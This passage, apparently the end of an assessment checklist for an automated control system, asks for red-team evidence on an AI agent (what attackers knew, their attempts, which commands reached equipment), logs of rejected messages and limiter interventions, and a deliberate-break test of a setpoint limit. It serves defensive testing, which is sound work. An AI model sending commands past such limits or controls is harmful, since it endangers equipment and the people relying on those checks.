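8. For an AI agent, what the attackers knew, how many attempts they made, and which commands reached the equipment.
9. Logs of rejected messages, false alarms and limiter interventions from normal service, with an explanation for any sudden change.

The assessor should also choose a check and ask the engineers to break it on the test bench, for instance by raising the setpoint limit from 4,500 to 5,500 mm, and then rerun the same test plan. If every test still passes, the plan doesn't test that limit, and its earlier passes are no evidence that the limit works.
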